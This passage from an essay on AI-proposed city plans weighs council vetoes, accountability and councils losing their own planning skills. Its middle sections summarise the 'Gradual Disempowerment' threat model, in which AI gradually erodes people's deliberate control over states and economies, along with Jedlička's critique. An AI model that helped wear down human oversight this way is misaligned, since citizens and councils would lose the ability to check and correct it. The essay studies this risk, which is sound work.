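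This division deals well with the wrong passenger forecast, but less well with a plan that met its objective and made the city worse. If the council chose the objective after a proper debate, voters know whom to blame. If the supplier chose it and councillors approved the plans without knowing the objective, holding the council responsible gives voters someone to punish but does little to prevent the next bad plan.

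### What a council loses by depending on the system

All the remedies so far assume that the council can still judge plans and refuse them. That ability may decline even if its legal powers stay the same. A city that receives good plans from an AI has little reason to replace planners who retire. After some years, few of its staff can design a bus network. The planners who could do so also used to tell councillors what was wrong with other people's plans, so without them the council gets worse at spotting faults.

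Rejection becomes more expensive too. Suppose a bus plan takes 60 months of one planner's work, and each month with the old timetable costs the city €200,000. Ten planners can produce an alternative in 6 months, so rejecting the AI's plan costs €1.2 million in delay. Two planners need 30 months, which raises the cost to €6 million. A sensible council with two planners would therefore accept an AI plan almost €6 million worse than what its own staff would eventually produce, even if its members read every page and voted with complete independence.

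*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader argument of this kind. It argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because these systems need people's work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work, that need weakens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people's deliberate control to weaken with it. They compare a state in this position to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes.

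In Kulveit and colleagues' milder scenario, public services improve and crime falls, while democratic procedures "persist formally but become less meaningful". Politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Oversight boards remain, but they may need more AI to understand what they are overseeing. Kulveit and colleagues also stress that human officials use discretion and sometimes refuse orders. A council that no longer employs a planner who rides route 12 to work loses someone who might have warned a councillor that the plan is a mistake.

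This can happen without anyone making an obviously bad decision. Each year's savings from employing fewer planners may be worthwhile on their own, and the council itself may vote for them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition adds to the pressure, because those who keep people in charge may fall behind those who don't. They also describe how firms and individuals stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, even before it can replace them. In a city, young people might stop training as transport planners, and a council that wanted its staff back would then find no one to hire.

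In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises this account for treating technology as the main force in history. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, and imagine a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, fought over them and sometimes changed their course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause sudden social conflict before the technology arrives.

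On this view, a city's growing dependence would become a political issue. An opposition party might promise to rehire the planners, bus drivers might strike, and residents might vote out a council for using a system that had worked well. Boston's parents stopped a timetable within weeks. But they knew what they stood to lose, whereas few people are likely to notice when a planner retires and the city doesn't fill the job.

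The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and conclude that they might not, because losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist in others. Jedlička includes lock-in, where early choices make later ones hard to reverse, among the social mechanisms that will shape AI's effects. Neither paper measures how fast institutions lose skills, and Jedlička offers his historical cases as illustrations, not predictions. A council could also become dependent on its AI without any wider catastrophe. Useful evidence about that risk would be how many planners the city still employs and how long they need to write a plan.

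### The same objections to human proposers

Councils and parliaments depended on other people's proposals long before AI. An objection that applies equally to a civil service may be a good one, but it isn't a reason to reject AI in particular.

| Objection | Civil service | Expert commission | Executive that dominates parliament | AI proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can't follow the reasons | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes | Often, and perhaps experts can't either |
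| No reason to expect shared aims | Weak where elected leaders set its goals | Strong if nobody has set its goals | Weak for its own voters | Strong unless the public or the council sets the objective |
| Proposer controls the agenda | Partly | Within its remit | Almost completely | Yes, unless the council takes control back |
| Nobody clearly answers for mistakes | A minister or mayor usually does | Often a problem | Voters can remove it | A problem unless rules assign responsibility |
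| Council loses its own skills | Yes, but the state keeps them | Limited if the commission is temporary | Yes, but the civil service keeps them | Yes, and the state may lose them too |

Danaher's complaint about hidden reasons also applies quite well to human experts. He notes that they may know more than they can put into words, or may be unable to explain their reasons to everyone else. AI may add a new problem, since even the specialists might not understand the system. An engineer who distrusts another engineer's bridge can check the calculations, but she can check much less of a system that nobody can interpret.

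The agenda objection is at least as strong against a dominant executive. If an AI worked towards an objective set by the council, elected members would have more influence than British MPs have over statutory instruments. Anyone who rejects AI proposals on these grounds should presumably object to the British arrangement too, as the Lords Constitution Committee did. But the fault isn't excusable in the AI arrangement just because democracies have tolerated it for decades.

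Voters can remove an executive, and a minister who relies on civil servants still has to defend the policy. Independent commissions are the closest human parallel to an AI in accountability, since their members don't have to win elections and may have left by the time a mistake is discovered.

The problem of dependence changes most when proposals come from an AI system instead of civil servants. A council that relies on civil servants loses skills of its own, but the skills remain in public hands, and a new mayor can give the same staff different instructions. If a city relies on a private supplier's system, those skills may leave the state, and the supplier can raise its price or withdraw the product. Neighbouring cities that use the same system may have no planners to lend.

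An AI also has advantages that officials can't match. A city can run it with five different objectives in an afternoon to see what it would have to give up for each. Kulveit and colleagues say AI appeals to governments partly because it wouldn't build its own power base or defy orders out of conviction. But they also count officials' ability to refuse orders as a protection for citizens, so replacing officials with a more obedient AI removes a check on whoever controls it.

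### What would make a veto legitimate

Someone who thinks authorisation is enough would require only that councillors win fair elections, that nobody deceive or coerce them, and that voters know how each of them voted. Porto Alegre's council would meet these conditions unless Rosário's silence about ChatGPT counted as deception.

If legitimacy depends on results, the council would have to show that its vetoes prevent more harm than they cause. Green's proposed trials would supply the evidence.

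On Danaher's argument, residents would have to be able to examine and challenge the main factors behind a plan, which could mean rejecting a better plan that nobody can explain. On Lafont's view, the public would first have to debate the goals, and councillors would need some reason to think the AI shares them. People in the minority would also need a justification that seriously addresses their objections, and an effective way to challenge the decision.

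Under Pettit's standard of equally shared control, citizens would need the power, through the council, to change the AI's objective, put subjects on the agenda, demand alternatives and rewrite the procedure. Consulting them on the goals would not be enough. Critics of the accountability gap would want the city to name, before each vote, who answers for the objective, the data, the approval and the execution.

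Anyone who worries about dependence on the AI would want proof that the council can still reject its proposals. For example, the city might keep enough planners to write a workable alternative within a few months, and have them write one every year without the AI.

A city could meet several of these conditions at once, but public debate about each objective would delay the better buses by months, and keeping ten planners would use up part of the savings that made the AI attractive. Someone who judges by results would expect the council to justify both the delay and the expense, while Lafont considers the debate part of what entitles the council to impose the plan on people who voted against it.
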